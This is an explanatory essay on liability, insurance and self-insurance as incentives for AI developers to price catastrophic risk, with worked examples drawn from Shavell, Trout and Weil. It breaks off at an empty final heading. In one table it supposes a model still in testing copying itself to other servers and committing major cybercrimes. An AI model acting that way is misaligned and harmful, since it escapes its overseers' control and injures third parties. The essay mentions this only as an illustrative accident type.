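# Whether outside insurers have more reason than self-insuring developers to price catastrophic AI risk

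## What it means to carry a catastrophic risk and to price it

Companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind train general-purpose AI systems and sell access to them. These developers could cause a very large accident. For example, a system might break into other people's computers while its makers are still testing it, or help somebody build a biological weapon. A developer can self-insure, which means keeping that risk and paying any loss from its own resources, or it can pay an outside insurer, a company it does not own, to cover the claims. Legal scholars, economists and people in the insurance trade disagree about which arrangement creates a stronger reason to estimate the danger, charge for it, and make an accident less likely. They disagree most about catastrophic losses, meaning rare and sudden losses above about $100 million, up to and including human extinction.

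### How insurance works

A warehouse worth $10 million with a 1% chance of burning down in any given year has an expected loss of $100,000 a year, which is the chance times the damage. In most years the owner loses nothing, but a fire would destroy the full $10 million, so the loss in any one year is never $100,000.

Claims are much more predictable for an insurer that covers 1,000 such warehouses, scattered so that their fires are independent. It expects ten fires and $100 million in claims a year, and in about nineteen years out of twenty there will be between four and sixteen fires. So it can charge each owner a yearly premium of perhaps $130,000, which covers the expected loss, the cost of running the business and a return for its investors. Pricing a risk here likewise means estimating the expected loss from an activity and charging it to whoever controls that activity.

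Now suppose all 1,000 warehouses are in one dry town, where a single fire would destroy them all. Expected claims are still $100 million a year, but the insurer pays nothing for decades and then owes $10 billion in an afternoon. Losses that hit many clients at once are called correlated losses. Pooling does not smooth them out, so the insurer needs a large stock of capital. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes reserves, which pay for the claims an insurer expects, from risk capital, which absorbs the claims it did not expect. Regulators typically want insurers to hold enough risk capital to survive a year so bad that it occurs only once in 200 years.

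Most policies leave part of the loss with the client. Suppose the warehouse policy has a deductible of $1 million, the amount the owner pays before the insurer pays anything, and a policy limit of $6 million, the most the insurer will pay. If the building burns down, the owner pays the first $1 million, the insurer pays the next $6 million, and the owner pays the last $3 million. An insured firm therefore still self-insures losses below the deductible and above the limit, and in a catastrophe the losses above the limit matter more. The insurer can also pass on part of its own losses by buying reinsurance, which is insurance for insurers. A reinsurer might cover all claims beyond $150 million in a year.

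Insurance also gives firms less reason to take care, where care means anything a firm spends or gives up to make an accident less likely or less severe. An owner insured against fire, for example, has less reason to replace old wiring. Economists call this fall in care moral hazard. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout 2025) lists the ways insurers counter it. They require deductibles, set each client's premium individually, inspect clients, turn away firms that fail to meet a safety standard, and refuse claims after gross negligence. Some also fund safety research. Trout judges insurance as a safety tool by whether these measures prevent more harm than the cover encourages, and calls any net reduction in harm the net regulatory effect.

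### Keeping the risk, and sharing it

A developer can self-insure by doing nothing. It buys no cover, sets nothing aside, and pays for any accident from whatever cash, property and borrowing power it has left.

A more orderly developer builds a reserve. The owners still bear the loss, but the money is more likely to be available when it is needed. A small side benefit is that someone in the company has to estimate the risk to decide how much to set aside.

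The most elaborate form of self-insurance is the captive, an insurance company owned by the firm it insures. A captive issues policies and collects premiums like any other insurer, but the premiums stay within the same corporate group. Trout (2026), in *Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance*, notes that Google and Microsoft already use captives, and he expects the major AI developers to rely on them if outside insurers refuse catastrophic risks. Trout, who works for an AI insurance start-up but finished this research before joining it, thinks captives lack the independence to check their parent companies.

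Captives can buy reinsurance, so insuring through one is not always pure self-insurance. *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (2026) describes captives, and similar insurers owned by several members, keeping the small, regular losses and buying reinsurance for losses above them. An outsider's capital is at stake in the reinsured slice, so it makes sense to count that slice as outside insurance and only the rest as self-insurance.

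A mutual falls between an outside insurer and self-insurance. It is an insurer, usually non-profit, owned by its policyholders. American nuclear operators have had one for years, Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited. If five AI developers held equal shares in a mutual and one of them caused a $1 billion claim, the other four would bear $800 million of it. That would give four well-informed rivals a reason to monitor the fifth. No single developer would control the board, but all five would belong to the industry whose risks they were judging.

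### Why liability has to come first

When a warehouse burns down, its owner bears the loss without any court ruling. But when AI harms third parties, meaning people who are neither the developer nor its customers, the developer bears their losses only if the law makes it pay.

Weil, Pistillo and colleagues (2024), in *Insuring Emerging Risks from AI*, describe four routes by which American law might do so:

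- Negligence law applies where a firm failed to take reasonable care.
- Products liability applies where a commercial seller's defective product injured someone.
- The doctrine of abnormally dangerous activities makes a firm pay for foreseeable harm even if it was careful. Lawyers call liability of this kind strict.
- Employers answer for wrongs their employees commit at work, and courts could plausibly extend that rule to AI agents acting on somebody's behalf.

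The *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group* on frontier AI suggested that encouraging insurance might steer market forces towards public safety. In comments on the report, Weil and Arnold (2025) replied that insurance will not do this without liability, because a developer that does not expect to pay for the harm it causes has no reason to insure against it. Making insurance compulsory would not fix this, because premiums would then stop tracking the risk.

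Suppose an activity carries a 1% yearly chance of doing $1 billion of harm to strangers. The expected harm is $10 million a year. If courts would make the developer pay in only one case out of ten, the insurer expects $1 million a year in claims, and competition will push the premium towards that figure. Even an accurate premium therefore reflects only the tenth of the harm that the developer can be made to pay for. According to Weil and Arnold, such a gap can come from holes in existing law, safe harbours (rules that shield a firm from lawsuits if it meets certain standards), federal law that overrides state law, or under-enforcement.

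Some harms will probably stay outside any liability rule. Weil (2024), in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, imagines that Meta releases a model openly, Chinese laboratories learn from it, and OpenAI, under pressure, rushes out a system that injures people. No court would plausibly hold Meta liable for those injuries, so neither Meta nor its insurer has a financial reason to price them. Other harms would create liabilities too large to collect in full. In episode 28 of the podcast AXRP (2024), Weil points out that if an AI system killed a million people, the damages would bankrupt the company and no plausible insurance policy would cover them. Lawyers call a firm judgment-proof when it cannot pay the full damages it could owe, and the part it cannot pay does not deter it.

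Writers who discuss liability as a precondition for insurance tend to leave out that it is equally a precondition for self-insurance. A developer that no court can hold liable has no financial risk to self-insure. Comparing how insurers and developers respond to the risk therefore makes sense only once the law makes the developer pay for the harm.

### Which accidents the dispute is about

Trout's 2025 article sorts accidents by victim and by size, with these examples for frontier AI:

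| | The victim is a customer | The victim is a third party |
|---|---|---|
| **Small and frequent** | A user comes to minor harm after following a model's bad advice | A model reproduces someone else's copyrighted material |
| **Above $100 million, rare and sudden** | A firm uses another company's coding agent, which puts a bug into a core technology platform and causes widespread shutdowns | A model still in testing copies itself to other servers and commits several major cybercrimes before anyone catches it |

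The columns matter because customers can protect themselves in ways that strangers can't. A customer can ask for a warranty, pay less, or go to a competitor, so the developer has some market incentive to make its product safe even when nobody sues. A stranger whose hospital goes offline never had a contract with the developer and couldn't have bargained for more care, so the incentive to protect strangers has to come mostly from liability. Trout therefore expects insurers to have the most room to improve matters where the loss is large and the victim is a third party.

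That corner of the table, however, covers everything from a $150 million hacking spree to human extinction, if the definition is taken to its limit. Trout and colleagues draw a further line at about $50 billion. They call risks above it societal-scale, and conventional private insurers can hardly cover them. An argument that works for losses just above $100 million may fail well before they reach $50 billion.

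### Wanting to know, being able to know, and wanting to prevent

People who argue about insurers often conflate three claims: that insurers have a reason to estimate the risk, that they can estimate it, and that they have a reason to reduce it. One of these claims can be true while another is false.

An insurer with billions at stake has a strong motive to learn how often AI causes losses, but it can't always find out. In an example from an Institute for Law & AI blog post, an attacker uses an AI tool to discover a software flaw and write the malicious code, and neither the victim nor the victim's insurer ever learns that AI played a part. Claims records built from such cases will be incomplete. A developer, by contrast, has the logs, the test results and the engineers, but it may see little point in paying for a precise estimate of a loss it could never cover.

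Estimating a risk also doesn't guarantee that anyone will reduce it. *Why Liability and Insurance Won't Save AI* (Schwarcz and Wolff, 2025) looks at insurance against hacking and data breaches, where most insurers set premiums by the client's revenue and industry. That may keep the insurer solvent, but a client that improves its security pays the same as one that doesn't, so the premium gives it no reason to improve. Trout (2026) partly answers this problem, arguing that even a crude premium discourages excessive activity because it rises as a company deploys its product more widely. That seems right, but a company can deploy less without deploying more safely, and much of the hope for reducing catastrophic AI risk rests on safer deployment.

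### The two arguments

The argument for outside insurers has four premises.

1. A developer can lose no more than it owns. Once an accident is large enough to bankrupt it, a larger one costs its owners nothing extra.
2. An insurer that covers the accident must pay real claims, and regulators oblige it to hold capital against rare disasters. If it estimates the risk too low, it loses money.
3. The insurer recovers the expected loss through the premium, so the developer pays for the danger every year and not only in the year of the accident.
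4. If the premium is risk-based, meaning that it rises and falls with the developer's own level of care, then safety saves the developer money straight away.

A developer with outside insurance would then face a price for catastrophic risk that a self-insuring developer can partly ignore. Weil makes a similar point when he says that compulsory insurance would bring in "a more cautious decision-maker". Trout adds that an insurer is not competing with its client's rivals for the AI market, and that young companies tend to neglect rare dangers.

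This works only if the developer buys cover, and a company that bankruptcy would protect anyway has little reason to. The insurer must also be able to tell a careful developer from a careless one. Even then, it pays only up to the policy limit, so it has no reason of its own to care how far the damage exceeds that limit.

Self-insurance has its own case, which starts from what the developer knows.

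1. The developer understands its systems better than any outsider. It trains them, tests them and sees failures that never become public.
2. It keeps the loss. Nobody else's money weakens its care, so there is no moral hazard to correct.
3. Outside insurers exclude or cap what they cannot price, and CSIS, in *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, already describes a wave of AI exclusions.
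4. Nobody collects after extinction. A reader commenting on the blog post *foom liability* puts it in legal terms: everyone with standing to sue would be dead. An insurer that will never have to pay has no financial reason to charge for that outcome.

On this view, an outside insurer makes the developer less careful about the losses it covers and doesn't cover the losses that matter most. Schwarcz and Wolff supply much of the evidence that insurers avoid covering catastrophes and cannot observe how careful a developer is, but they don't conclude that developers should be left to insure themselves. They want rules that apply before an accident, such as mandatory audits and incident reports.

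This argument is weakest where it moves from knowledge to motive. A developer may know more than anyone about the risk and still have no reason to estimate it or act on the estimate. The premise about extinction also gives self-insurance little support, since nobody would be left to sue the developer either. It shows that insurers would add nothing, but not whether developers have enough reason of their own to price the risk.

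One side says that a self-insuring developer bears the loss from an accident, and the other says that the developer's loss is capped. The first claim is true of smaller accidents and the second of accidents large enough to exceed the cap. Much of the disagreement arises because the two sides don't say how large an accident they mean.

### An invented developer

Suppose a developer has $50 billion in assets that courts could collect for claimants after an accident. That may be far less than the company's stock-market value the day before, because a share price can collapse within hours of a disaster.

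The developer is deciding whether to adopt one safety measure, perhaps a longer round of testing before each release. The measure would cut the chance of an accident from 2% a year to 1%. These figures keep the arithmetic easy and are not estimates of any real company's risk.

The accident may cost $20 billion, cost $500 billion, or end humanity. For comparison, Trout's 2026 article puts the cost of the 2017 NotPetya cyberattack at roughly $10 billion worldwide and that of the coronavirus pandemic at roughly $16 trillion for the United States alone.

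We assume that the law holds the developer liable for all the harm, that at most one such accident can happen in a year, and, to begin with, that the developer's owners care only about money. We leave the price of the safety measure open because we want to find the most the developer would pay for it each year, first when the developer carries the risk itself and then when an outside insurer covers it. We compare both amounts with what the measure is worth to everyone the accident could hurt.

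## Losses the developer can pay itself

The hypothetical developer's $50 billion would cover the $20 billion accident. The safety measure cuts the yearly chance of that accident from 2% to 1%, which lowers the expected loss from $400 million a year to $200 million. The measure is therefore worth $200 million a year to everyone the accident could hurt. The developer has the right incentive if it would pay up to that amount for the measure.

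### Why a solvent developer has the right incentive

The Harvard law professor Shavell (2005), in *Liability for Accidents*, sets out the standard argument, which he credits to work that Brown published in 1973. Let x be the amount a firm spends on care and H the harm that an accident would do. The chance of an accident is p(x). It falls as x rises, but each extra dollar lowers it by less than the dollar before. Society as a whole pays for the care and suffers the accidents, so its expected cost is:

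x + p(x)H

Under strict liability, the firm pays for its own care and must compensate victims in full, whether or not it was careless. Its expected cost is therefore also x + p(x)H, so a firm minimizing its own costs will choose the same x as a planner minimizing total costs. At that level, the last dollar spent on care reduces expected harm by exactly one dollar.

Suppose that $100 million a year of extra testing cuts the chance of the accident from 2% to 1%, and that another $100 million would cut it to 0.8%. The first $100 million saves $200 million in expected damages, so the developer spends it. The second would save only $40 million, so the developer stops there, as society would want. To get this result, the court only has to measure the harm and make the developer pay for it, without knowing anything about testing.

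The argument is less reassuring under negligence law, which courts apply to most accidents. If a court sets the required level of care correctly, a rational firm will meet it to avoid liability. But a firm that meets the standard pays nothing for the accidents that still happen. The developer would run the first round of extra testing, and the remaining $200 million a year of expected harm would fall on the victims. Neither the developer nor an insurer would then have a financial reason to price that harm. Shavell shows that firms in this position take the right care each time they act but act too often, which for an AI developer could mean deploying its systems too widely. Negligence law also fails to enforce any kind of care that a court can't observe.

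### What an outside insurer changes

Now suppose an outside insurer covers the whole $20 billion. This is a generous assumption, because Trout estimates that a company can assemble at most about that much cover, even by stacking several policies. Suppose also that the insurer charges an actuarially fair premium, which equals the claims it expects to pay, with nothing added for running costs or returns to investors.

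| | Yearly cost of the risk without the measure | Yearly cost of the risk with the measure | Most the developer would pay for the measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Self-insured** | $400 million in expected losses | $200 million in expected losses | $200 million |
| **Fully insured, and the insurer can see the developer's care** | $400 million premium | $200 million premium | $200 million |
| **Fully insured, and the insurer can't see the developer's care** | $400 million premium | $400 million premium | Nothing |

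An insurer that can check whether the developer runs the longer tests will quote a lower price if it does, so the developer saves on its premium what it would otherwise have saved in expected losses. An insurer that can't check has to quote a single price, and it will charge $400 million because it knows that a fully covered developer has no reason to pay for the tests.

This is the simplest form of moral hazard. *On Liability and Insurance* (Shavell, 1982) works out how liability insurance affects how much care clients take, both when insurers have information about their clients' behaviour and when they don't.

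The developer's incentive to take care depends on the size of the discount, and as Trout observes, the insurer can get the discount right even if the premium is wrong. Suppose the insurer thinks the yearly chance of a loss is 3% without the measure and 2% with it. It will overcharge the developer in both cases, but the discount will still be $200 million.

An insurer that can't observe how careful a client is can also refuse to cover the whole loss. Shavell (2000), in *On the Social Function and the Regulation of Liability Insurance*, gives the example of a $1,000 precaution that cuts the chance of a $100,000 liability from 10% to 7%. A client with full cover skips the precaution and pays a $10,000 premium. A client with $60,000 of cover takes it, because cutting the risk by 3 percentage points saves an expected $1,200 on the $40,000 it would have to pay itself. The insurer expects this and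 charges $4,200, which is 7% of $60,000. Including the precaution and the $2,800 the client expects to lose on its own share, its total expected cost is $8,000, so it is better off than with full cover.

Partial cover works less well when the precaution costs more. If our developer insured $12 billion of the $20 billion and kept $8 billion, the measure would save it 1% of $8 billion, or $80 million a year. It would adopt the measure if it cost $50 million but not if it cost $150 million, although the measure is worth $200 million to the potential victims in both cases.

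An insurer that can't monitor its client beforehand may still be able to investigate after an accident. Shavell notes that a policy that pays only if the client took the agreed precautions restores the client's full incentive to take care. With $20 billion at stake, the insurer would certainly investigate. But the two sides would have to agree in advance which precautions count, which is hard when the technology changes every few months, and the developer's records would have to survive the accident.

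In this model, outside insurance produces as much care as self-insurance when the insurer can see everything that matters, and less otherwise. Owners buy it because they would rather pay a steady premium than risk losing $20 billion in one year. Shavell's injurers are also risk-averse, and he concludes that the state should neither forbid nor require liability insurance unless something has already weakened the incentive that liability provides. So anyone who thinks insurers would make a solvent developer safer has to show that one of the model's assumptions fails.

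### Customers and strangers

One of Shavell's assumptions is that the injurer and the victim are strangers with no contract between them. When the victims are customers, the developer has a second reason to take care, and an insurer has less to add.

Suppose the $20 billion accident would harm only the developer's customers, and they had no legal right to sue. If they knew the odds, they would pay up to $200 million a year more in total for the safer system. The developer could then recover the cost of the measure through its prices, but strangers can't reward it this way because they don't buy from it.

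Trout reviews the economic literature and finds that customers discipline firms imperfectly. The harder it is for customers to judge a product's safety, the further a firm's care tends to fall below the right level. But firms selling very similar products sometimes compete for customers by spending too much on safety. Empirical studies find that greater liability sometimes has little or no effect on product safety. Trout concludes that insurance against harm to customers has limited scope to improve care. It also has limited scope to reduce care, because a fully insured firm still loses sales if its product is dangerous.

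His AI example is hallucination, where a language model presents invented claims as fact. Hallucination makes models less useful and slows their adoption by banks and other cautious customers. A developer that solved the problem would gain a large advantage over its competitors, so developers work on it without an insurer telling them to.

Insurers can still help customers tell safe systems from unsafe ones by selling warranties and certificates. Several start-ups and older companies such as Munich Re already do this for AI. Trout sees both supply and demand in this market, and so finds it hard to argue that governments need to intervene.

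The distinction between customers and strangers matters less for rare disasters. A company that buys a coding agent can see within a week whether it writes good code, but not whether it has a one-in-a-thousand chance of bringing down the company's network. Trout accepts that business customers struggle to evaluate these systems. Customers who can't estimate a danger won't pay to avoid it, so the developer has little more reason to protect them from it than to protect strangers.

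### Where real developers may depart from the model

Trout makes the most detailed case that developers take too little care even when they could pay for an accident. He works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which sells AI insurance and so has an interest in the answer, though he says the company didn't fund the research. The Centre for the Governance of AI and the Cambridge Boston Alignment Initiative supported it.

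Trout agrees with Shavell that insurance can't improve on a world where incentives already work. He therefore looks for distortions, which are anything that pushes care away from the efficient level. He had earlier argued that the main distortion was developers' inability to pay for a catastrophe. But when he reviewed company finances in mid-2025, he was surprised to find it very implausible that a $20 billion liability would exceed what Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta or Amazon could pay, though it might well have bankrupted many of the start-ups.

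Trout imagines Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of xAI having to keep $20 billion, or even $80 billion, in cash at all times in case of an accident. He doubts that either man would run his company much differently. If he is right, making sure that developers can pay won't be enough to make them careful, and something other than insolvency must explain why.

### The race for market share

His leading candidate is competition. If leading in AI today makes it easier to stay ahead later, each developer will spend its money on whatever puts it in the lead soonest. Making a model more capable brings in customers, but preventing a rare disaster to strangers mostly doesn't and may delay a release. A start-up that depends on fresh investment also has to worry that falling behind could put it out of business long before any accident does.

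Trout's evidence of the race is that investors in early 2025 valued OpenAI at about 75 times its last annual revenue and xAI at about 800 times. As evidence that safety suffers, he cites press reports that leading developers rushed their tests for dangerous capabilities or ran them only after release. He also notes that OpenAI disbanded the team that worked on controlling future superhuman systems. In a survey of machine-learning researchers, 70% said the field should give safety research more priority or much more. When the survey's examples of safety research included work on biased AI, that share stayed the same, but fewer people chose "much more". Trout infers that developers neglect catastrophic risks in particular.

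The valuations show that investors expect an enormous market, but they don't show that developers are careless. The survey measures what researchers think of their field rather than what any company spends. The press reports are the most direct evidence, but they are anecdotes, and Trout says that racing can in principle produce too much safety research as well as too little. Competition seems likely to make developers less careful, though nobody in this literature has measured by how much.

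Even if it does, a premium won't fix the problem. Suppose the longer tests cost $50 million a year to run and also delay each release, so that $300 million a year in profit goes to a rival. The developer would lose $350 million to save $200 million, so it decides against testing. Society would decide differently, because the $300 million still goes to someone, the rival's owners. The cost to society is the $50 million plus whatever customers lose by waiting.

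Now the developer buys full cover from an insurer that sees everything and charges a fair premium. Testing would cut the premium by $200 million but cost $350 million, so the developer still chooses not to test. Trout concedes that insurance would not change the trade-off if insurers could influence their clients only through actuarially fair premiums.

Trout thinks insurers can help only in other ways, such as setting conditions, funding research, lobbying for stricter rules or refusing cover. Because an insurer has no stake in which client wins the race, it could require three months of testing from every client, so that none would lose ground to another by testing. He expects this to set a minimum standard that the race can't push developers below, though not to produce exactly the right amount of care.

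An insurer can set conditions only if the developer needs the policy. A developer with $50 billion can reject the conditions, keep the risk and release on schedule. If one insurer demands three months of testing, the developer can also look for another that demands one. So something else has to make the developer need insurance, such as a law that requires it or business partners who insist on it. If a law requires it, much of the improvement is due to the law, and a regulator could in principle impose the same testing requirement directly.

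An insurer pays the claims and gets none of the benefits of a faster release, so it is indifferent to the race but also has little reason to weigh those benefits properly. If it faced no competition, it could demand tests that cost society more than they save.

### Costs and benefits that fall on others

Safety research may face a different problem, even without a race between developers. A developer that discovers a better way to control its models pays for all of the research, but its rivals can learn the method by reading about it or hiring the people who discovered it.

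Suppose a research programme costs $300 million a year and would cut the yearly chance of the $20 billion accident by one percentage point at each of five developers. Each developer's expected losses would fall by only $200 million a year, so none would fund the programme alone. An insurer that covered all five would save $1 billion a year in expected claims, at least until it had to lower its premiums, so it might well fund it. Trout compares this to fireproofing a house, where the owner ignores the benefit to the neighbours but a company that insures the whole street takes it into account.

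American car insurers jointly fund an institute that rates how well vehicles protect people in a crash. But Trout calls such cooperation the exception, because insurers can copy from one another. If one insurer pays for research that makes its clients safer, a competitor can offer those clients a lower premium without having paid for the research. The problem eases only if one insurer has most of the market.

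The evidence that AI developers underspend for this reason is indirect. Trout argues that knowledge leaks more easily than physical assets do, and that much safety research is still at an early, exploratory stage, which firms usually leave to public grants. His closest comparison is pollution control, where one study found that firms in more concentrated industries invested more, but later work contradicted that finding. He also expects insurers to fund only research that bears on products they already cover, such as tests for dangerous capabilities, and not speculative new ways of building AI.

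Developers could also pay for the research together, at $60 million each in the example. They would have to trust one another and stay within antitrust law, but they wouldn't need an outside insurer.

A shared reputation creates a similar problem. If one developer causes a notorious accident, the public may turn against all of them and governments may restrict the whole industry. Each developer therefore pays for its own precautions, while part of the benefit goes to its competitors. No AI accident has yet tested this, so Trout uses evidence from nuclear power. The 1979 accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania damaged the entire American nuclear industry, and Japan shut down nearly all its reactors for several years after the Fukushima accident in 2011. American operators responded to Three Mile Island by founding the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which inspects and grades plants.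 The operators' mutual insurer, Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, insures only members of the institute and uses the institute's inspections to help set premiums.

It is less clear that an ordinary insurer would have done the same. A liability insurer pays the victims of an accident but doesn't compensate other developers for the customers they lose, so its premium doesn't reflect that loss. American Nuclear Insurers, which the operators don't own, was already covering the plants' liability at the time of the Three Mile Island accident. Trout grants that sceptics have a point when they raise this, but he takes it as a sign that mutuals handle shared problems better. That is plausible, because a mutual's owners are the firms whose reputation is at stake. But it is an argument for having developers insure one another, not for having an outsider insure them.

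A company can protect its reputation without protecting the public. After the accident at Three Mile Island, the plant's owner sued the reactor's manufacturer, and damaging information about both companies began to come out. Other plant owners pressed for a settlement to avoid further publicity, and the case ended abruptly.

The last cost of this kind falls on taxpayers. Governments find it hard to let an important industry collapse or leave disaster victims without help, and a firm that expects such help has less reason to be careful. Economists call this charity hazard. If the developer expects public money to cover $5 billion of the $20 billion, the measure is worth only $150 million a year to it.

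At this size of loss, charity hazard looks like the weakest of Trout's distortions, because the developer can pay and the government has little reason to pay for it. Government charity seems to have been quite limited after the *Deepwater Horizon* oil spill of 2010, though Trout says he took only a cursory look. American administrations of both parties have come to treat AI as vital to the economy and to national security, which makes some form of rescue more likely, but Trout says an AI disaster might provoke a crackdown instead of a bailout.

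Insurers could take over some of the emergency work, as they do under American nuclear liability law, where they are ready to send money and claims staff as soon as an accident happens. But an insurer may count on public help as much as its client does. The American government shares terrorism losses with insurers and charges them what Trout describes as essentially flat rates, and he cites evidence that this made the insurers less careful.

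### Managers and founders

The argument so far assumes that the people running the developer understand the risk and act in the owners' interest. If they don't, even a fair premium can help.

If a manager expects to stay for four years and the yearly chance of an accident is 2%, there is a 92% chance that nothing will happen in that time. If the safety measure costs $150 million a year, the manager can cancel it, report higher profits and very probably leave before an accident happens. Trout cites a large body of sociological research in which managers resist safety spending that cuts into profits. The sociologist John Downer argues that short tenures and quarterly earnings reports make it hard to hold anyone accountable for preventing very rare accidents. Trout says little about AI developers in particular, beyond observing that start-ups are under pressure to grow fast.

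With a risk-based premium, the danger appears as an expense in this year's accounts. If a manager cancels the measure, the premium rises by $200 million at the next renewal, and the manager has to explain the increase. A 2013 Cato Institute article similarly argues that insurance turns a vague threat of liability into something concrete.

The owners of a self-insuring developer could copy some of this by having a captive insurer charge each division a yearly premium based on its safety record. They would want to do it, since the short-sighted manager is wasting their money. But senior managers would probably have a say in how the captive set its prices. Outside insurers have a similar problem, because an underwriter can sell cheap policies this year and leave the claims to a successor.

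Overconfidence is different, because an overconfident founder believes he is acting in the company's interest. Suppose he thinks the yearly chance of the accident is 0.2%, and that the measure would cut it to 0.1%. He will value the measure at $20 million a year when it is worth $200 million. If the developer buys cover from an insurer that has the odds right, the insurer will offer a $200 million discount for the measure, and the founder will take it even if he thinks the insurer overestimates the measure's value.

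Fairly solid psychological research finds that people tend to buy too little insurance against rare, severe losses. They often round very small probabilities down to zero, and many who judge the average risk correctly still believe their own risk is lower. Trout reports that managers show these biases too, though less so in older firms whose industries have already been through a disaster. Founders of technology start-ups are known for optimism and appetite for risk, and venture capital rewards both. There may also be a selection effect, since the developer most willing to race ahead is probably the one that most underestimates the danger.

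It is harder to say whether this optimism describes the leaders of AI companies. Trout quotes Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, putting the chance of a civilisation-scale catastrophe at 10% to 25%. Somebody who says that in public isn't treating the risk as zero. He could still believe that his own company is safer than its competitors, which is the more specific kind of optimism in the research, but Trout doesn't show that Amodei or any other AI founder mistakenly believes this.

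This helps only if the insurer knows the odds better than the founder does. Trout admits that the lack of accident data is a problem for both. He thinks insurers have an advantage because they specialize in estimating rare losses and have learned to charge more when they are unsure. He also cites an experiment in which insurance reduced people's care less when the chance of loss was very low, perhaps because people who ignore a danger take few precautions anyway. If founders behave the same way, insuring them does less harm than the standard model predicts.

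The founder who most needs an outside insurer's estimate is unlikely to pay for it. Suppose he puts his company's expected losses from an accident at $40 million a year, and the insurer wants $400 million to cover them. Because the company can pay for the accident itself, he can self-insure and release his next model without accepting the insurer's estimate. Trout therefore wants the law to require insurance and to stop developers from meeting the requirement through captives, which are insurers they own.

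## Losses larger than the developer's assets

The $500 billion accident would do ten times as much harm as our developer could pay for. Courts would collect its $50 billion, the owners would lose the company, and the victims would go without the other $450 billion. Victims normally can't pursue the owners for the rest because shareholders have limited liability, which means they don't answer for a corporation's debts. A shareholder who put $1 million into the developer can lose the $1 million but not her house. Courts occasionally make an exception, called piercing the corporate veil, and hold shareholders responsible for a company's wrongs.

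### How limited assets weaken the incentive

Shavell (1986), in *The Judgment Proof Problem*, worked out how a firm behaves when it can't pay for all the harm it might do. Someone with $30,000 treats a liability of $100,000 exactly like a liability of $30,000, since he loses everything either way. Let y be the firm's assets, and let x, p(x) and H again stand for its spending on care, the chance of an accident and the harm. Under strict liability the firm's expected cost is then:

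x + p(x) × min(y, H)

The term min(y, H) is the smaller of y and H. The harm in the $20 billion accident is less than the developer's assets, so the developer still takes the right amount of care. The $500 billion accident exceeds those assets, so the developer's calculation no longer depends on the size of the harm.

The safety measure, which cuts the yearly chance of the accident from 2% to 1%, lowers the public's expected loss from $10 billion a year to $5 billion, but lowers the developer's own only from $1 billion to $0.5 billion. The developer would therefore pay at most $0.5 billion a year for a measure worth $5 billion a year to the public, and it would reject a testing programme that cost $1 billion. If it could raise its spending on care gradually, it would stop when another dollar reduced its own expected loss by only a dollar, even though that dollar would still reduce the public's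 by about ten.

The owners have even less reason to limit the damage from an accident that does happen. Once the harm passes $50 billion, they lose the same amount whether it reaches $60 billion or $5 trillion. Suppose a faster way of shutting systems down would hold the damage to $100 billion instead of $500 billion, without changing the 2% chance of an accident. It would cut the potential victims' expected losses by $8 billion a year without reducing the owners' losses.

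Limited assets also distort the decision whether to run a risky activity at all. Shavell's example is an electric utility with $100 million that builds a nuclear plant capable of doing billions of dollars of harm, because it considers only the $100 million it could lose. Similarly, our developer would launch a system that earned $2 billion a year but created $10 billion a year in expected harm, because the developer would bear only $1 billion of that harm.

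Negligence law gives the developer somewhat more reason to adopt the measure than strict liability does. Under strict liability, a developer that adopts it still faces a 1% chance of losing everything. If courts treat the measure as the required standard of care, a developer that adopts it owes nothing after an accident. Adopting it then removes the full 2% chance of losing $50 billion, which saves the developer an expected $1 billion a year. That is twice what the developer would pay for the measure under strict liability, but only a fifth of what the measure is worth.

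### Why the developer won't buy the cover itself

A person with $30,000 who insures a $100,000 liability spends 70% of his premium on losses he would never have borne. For our developer the share is 90%, because with the measure in place a fair premium for $500 billion of cover would be $5 billion a year, while the owners' expected loss without insurance is $0.5 billion.

A smaller policy wouldn't help the developer's owners either. If the developer bought $20 billion of cover, the $500 billion accident would still bankrupt it. The insurer's money would go to the victims, and the owners would have paid premiums without any benefit to themselves. Shavell concludes that a firm that cares only about its average profit buys no cover when its assets are smaller than the harm. A risk-averse firm may buy some, but only if its assets are above a certain level.

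The developer might still insure against smaller accidents that it could survive, but it will insure against one that would ruin it only if someone requires it to.

### What compulsory cover would add

Suppose the law requires the developer to carry $20 billion of cover, and the insurer can see whether the developer runs the longer tests. As before, the tests cut the fair premium from $400 million a year to $200 million. They already save the developer $500 million a year by protecting its own assets, so it would now pay up to $700 million a year for them. But the developer and the insurer together would still have only $70 billion at stake. The other $430 billion of the loss would fall on the victims, or on governments if they chose to help, and closing that gap would take $450 billion of cover in total.

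If the insurer can't observe how much care the developer takes, it can't offer a discount for taking more, so the policy adds no incentive. Shavell (2005), in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance*, shows that the policy even weakens the existing incentive, because the premium reduces the money the owners stand to lose. A person with $200,000 who faces a $1 million liability and pays $30,000 for a policy has only $170,000 left to lose, so he takes less care. Our developer would pay $400 million and have $49.6 billion left, lowering the measure's annual value to it from $500 million to $496 million. That reduction is trivial, but it grows with the size of the policy.

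| Compulsory cover | Most the developer would pay for the measure if the insurer can see its care | Most it would pay if the insurer can't |
|---|---|---|
| **None** | $0.5 billion | $0.5 billion |
| **$20 billion** | About $0.7 billion | Just under $0.5 billion |
| **$450 billion** | About $5 billion | About $0.4 billion |
| **$500 billion** | $5 billion | Nothing |

The bottom row shows how much depends on what the insurer can observe. In another of Shavell's examples, the law makes a utility with $200 million in assets carry a $1 billion policy for its nuclear plant. The utility might otherwise pay for extra inspections and better training to protect its own $200 million, but with the policy it has no financial reason to do so unless its insurer would notice.

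Even then, a large policy would discourage the developer from running dangerous systems at all. If it had $500 billion of cover from an insurer that couldn't see how careful it was, it would pay $10 billion a year, so it would drop any system that earned less than that. It would be careless with the systems it kept, but it would run fewer of them. With $20 billion of cover, the premium would be $400 million a year and would discourage it much less.

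Whether the policy pays before or after the developer's own money also matters. According to Trout, Weil would have the policy pay only once the developer's assets are gone, to keep moral hazard low. The order makes no difference in a $500 billion accident, because the policy and the developer's assets would both run out. In a $20 billion accident, Weil's order would leave the developer to pay for everything itself, so it would keep its full incentive to be careful.

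### Requiring assets instead of insurance

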